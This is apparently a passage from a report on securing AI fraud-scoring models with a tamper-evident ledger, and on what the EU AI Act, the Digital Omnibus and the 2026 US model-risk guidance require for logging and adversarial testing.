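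The ledger preserved evidence of the fraud but didn't prevent it, because the manager could approve the payments despite the model's warnings. A rule that nobody may approve a payment they submitted would have blocked all five approvals, whatever the model's score. Auditors might also have learned less if the manager had approved the payments more slowly. Solozobov notes that a record of human review can't show whether the reviewer considered the case or just clicked a button.

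The simulation doesn't test how hard the ledger is to alter, because Wang assumes that the attacker can't take over the ledger or forge signatures. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on who runs the ledger's computers. Wang advises against a ledger run by one company, since its administrator could rewrite the history, and recommends including outside auditors. A group running a ledger together can typically tolerate dishonest members only if they make up less than a third of it, so by that standard a group of three, the size of Wang's prototype, can't tolerate any.

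Someone who controls the model's server can also send the ledger false scores. Wang suggests registering a fingerprint of the model's file, running the model on hardware that certifies which program ran, or requiring two of three independent servers to agree. These measures make it harder to misreport a score, but they don't help if the model itself gives a low score to a payment designed to evade detection. Three servers running the same model would all give that payment a low score. Wang acknowledges that the study didn't test evasion and that the ledger records whatever the model predicts.

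### What the law requires

The EU AI Act covers records and robustness in separate articles, which apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the database searched, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't mention scores, thresholds or rule versions. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* likewise finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record. The required logs may therefore not be enough to replay a decision, and Article 12 doesn't require adversarial testing.

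*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must include measures against manipulated training data and inputs designed to fool a model, but only "where appropriate". They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article doesn't explicitly require anyone to attack the system before selling it, or to report an attack success rate.

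A provider may still need tests to show that its measures work. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists documented error rates and reports of robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". Such tests might not involve an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes *adversarial* robustness from *non-adversarial* robustness, which often concerns natural changes in the data. A fraud model might stay accurate when customers' spending habits change but still miss a thief who adjusts each payment to lower its fraud score.

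Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Omnibus left Article 15's sentence on adversarial inputs in place.

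Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that Annex III includes creditworthiness assessment, but a bank can't assume that the duties for high-risk systems also cover its payment-fraud model. If a private lender's high-risk system is in use before the deadline, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and other AI models, normally including fraud scorers, but excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore LLM judges. A bank's wider risk practices should determine the controls for those excluded AI systems, according to the guidance. It also excludes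 rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, such as a fixed $500 limit.

The guidance recommends examining the design of the models it covers, comparing their predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring their performance as conditions change. It also recommends review by independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. Those experts could choose to attack the model, but the guidance doesn't mention adversarial testing. A comparison with last year's outcomes includes the frauds people attempted then, but not frauds adapted to the current model.

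The guidance calls adequate documentation helpful but sets no enforceable standard. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.
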